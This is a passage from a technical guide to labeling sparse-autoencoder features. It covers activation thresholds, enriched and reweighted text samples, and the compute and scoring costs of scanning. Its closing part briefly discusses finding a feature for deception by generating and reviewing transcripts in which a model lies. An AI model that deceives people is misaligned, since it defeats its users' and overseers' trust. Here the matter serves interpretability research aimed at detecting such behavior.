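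The rule is too strict for some features. A feature for a single word doesn't need varied passages, because the word alone activates it. EleutherAI looked for such features by selecting those with 20 or fewer different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then put each token into a sentence with 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. If a feature fires about as strongly in these random sentences as in ordinary text, a handful of strong passages is probably enough.

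### How the thresholds change the verdict

None of the numbers in the rule comes from theory. Twenty strong passages would fill half of a 40-passage prompt, and five is roughly the fewest from which one might see a pattern. The next table shows the results of changing one choice at a time. The date feature gets a plain label in every case.

| Change | Lighthouses | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Label | Add targeted text |
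| 40 distinct passages instead of 20 | Label, stating the range | Add targeted text |
| Strong range starts at 75% of the reference maximum | Search more tokens | Add targeted text |
| Strong range starts at 25% | Label | Label, stating the range |
| No chat transcripts in the reference pool | Label | Label |

With the 75% threshold, the lighthouse feature has only four strong passages in 100 million tokens. The researcher would need about 700 million tokens for a 95% chance of finding at least 20. With the 25% threshold, nine of the retraction passages count as strong, which gives that feature a qualified label about the wrong subject.

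The last row is the most worrying. Without the chats, the retraction feature's highest activation in the pool is 8, so its strong range starts at 4. The labeling corpus has 26 documents above that level, with at least 22 distinct passages, and the ratio is 0.85. The feature passes every test and gets the label "correction and retraction notices". Changing the other thresholds can't make up for a reference pool that lacks the right kind of text, so varying the pool is probably a better use of effort than tuning the rule.

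Published pipelines also choose their cutoffs by convention. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol that skips a feature if fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments activate it. Each fragment is 64 tokens long, so a feature must activate in at least about one fragment per 160,000 tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues searched only 320,000 tokens per corpus and required ten activating examples, or one per 32,000 tokens. This requirement removed 51% of the features they had sampled from the model Apertus-8B. Many of those features might have passed in a corpus ten times the size.

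### Enriched text

If a feature fires a hundred times as often in one kind of text, and the same share of its firings is strong, the researcher needs a hundredth as many tokens of that text. For the exponential feature discussed earlier, this would reduce the requirement from 1.2 billion tokens to 12 million.

Suppose she reads the 12 strong chats for the retraction feature and notices that in five of them, the user had asked where a reference came from. Such chats make up 0.4% of the chat text. She finds more of them with a keyword search, and strong documents are a hundred times as common in these chats, at one in 170,000 tokens instead of one in 17 million. She now needs 4.7 million tokens, instead of 465 million from ordinary chats, for a 95% chance of at least 20 strong documents.

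A kind of text that makes up a share $W$ of the total can contain strong documents at no more than $1/W$ times the average rate, because at a higher rate it would contain more strong documents than exist. So only text that makes up 1% or less of the total can be enriched a hundredfold. Here, the keyword search finds 0.4% of the text, and a hundredfold enrichment means that this text contains 40% of the strong documents. The other 60% are in chats that the search doesn't find.

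Adding enriched text distorts the frequencies. Suppose the 4.7 million tokens contain 28 strong documents. Together with the original 12 in 200 million tokens, that makes 40 in about 205 million, a rate more than three times too high. To correct it, she works out the rate in each kind of text separately and weights it by that kind's share of the whole:

$$\text{rate} = \sum_s W_s\,\frac{n_s}{N_s}$$

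Here $n_s$ is the number of strong documents found in $N_s$ tokens of kind $s$. The enriched chats have 6.0 strong documents per million tokens and the others have 0.035. The average of these rates, weighted by 0.004 and 0.996, is 0.059 per million, or about one strong document per 17 million tokens, which agrees with the original sample.

This works only if she knows the shares. Text that she collected by hand or had a language model write may have no meaningful share, so she should report the counts by source instead of combining them.

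Reweighting corrects the estimated frequency but doesn't change the passages in the explainer's prompt. If all 20 strong passages there are about a user questioning a reference, the label may well be about questions. She should include some of the seven strong chats that the keyword search would have missed.

### What the scan costs

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. For the whole pool this comes to

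$$2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (1.2 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. An accelerator that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would take about 15 hours. That speed is an assumption, and a badly optimized program could easily take several times as long.

Running the SAE adds about 5% for a model whose internal vectors have around 3,600 entries, but the program can stop at the layer the SAE reads. If that layer is halfway through the model, the scan takes about eight hours. The labeling corpus adds a twelfth to the total, or nothing if it is already part of the pool.

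Scoring the labels may well cost more than the scan. Paulo and colleagues estimate $588 per 100,000 features for detection scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, or about $770 for this dictionary. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, the 15-hour scan costs $45. Prices will have changed since their estimate, but skipping the scan to save money makes little sense when paying to score every label.

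The scan takes little compute per feature because all 131,072 features share its 1.2 billion tokens, which comes to about 9,200 tokens each. Liu and colleagues process 0.59 million token positions to probe a single feature with short inputs. For only three features, probing is probably the better place to start, as long as the features don't depend on long contexts.

### When suitable text is the limit

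For the retraction feature, the model can process 4.7 million tokens of enriched chats in about three and a half minutes. Getting those chats is harder. They make up 0.4% of chat text, so the researcher must search an archive of about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly nine times the chat data that Neuronpedia searches for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. A keyword search through the archive takes almost no compute, but most large chat collections belong to companies that don't publish them.

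High-level features make the imbalance more extreme. If each transcript of deception is 5,000 tokens long, 28 of them total 140,000 tokens, which the model can process in about six seconds. But suitable transcripts are hard to find, because each must include the context that makes a statement a lie, and they must come from different situations.

The researcher can have the model generate transcripts. If the behavior appears in one conversation out of 1,000, she needs about 28,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least 20 examples. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 56 million tokens, less than a twentieth of the pool, although generating text is slower than reading it. Somebody then has to find the 20 or so conversations that contain the behavior. Sorting by the feature's own activation would find the strongest activations quickly, but it can't show whether the feature fails to activate on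 other examples of the same behavior. To check that, a person or another model has to read the conversations without looking at the activations.
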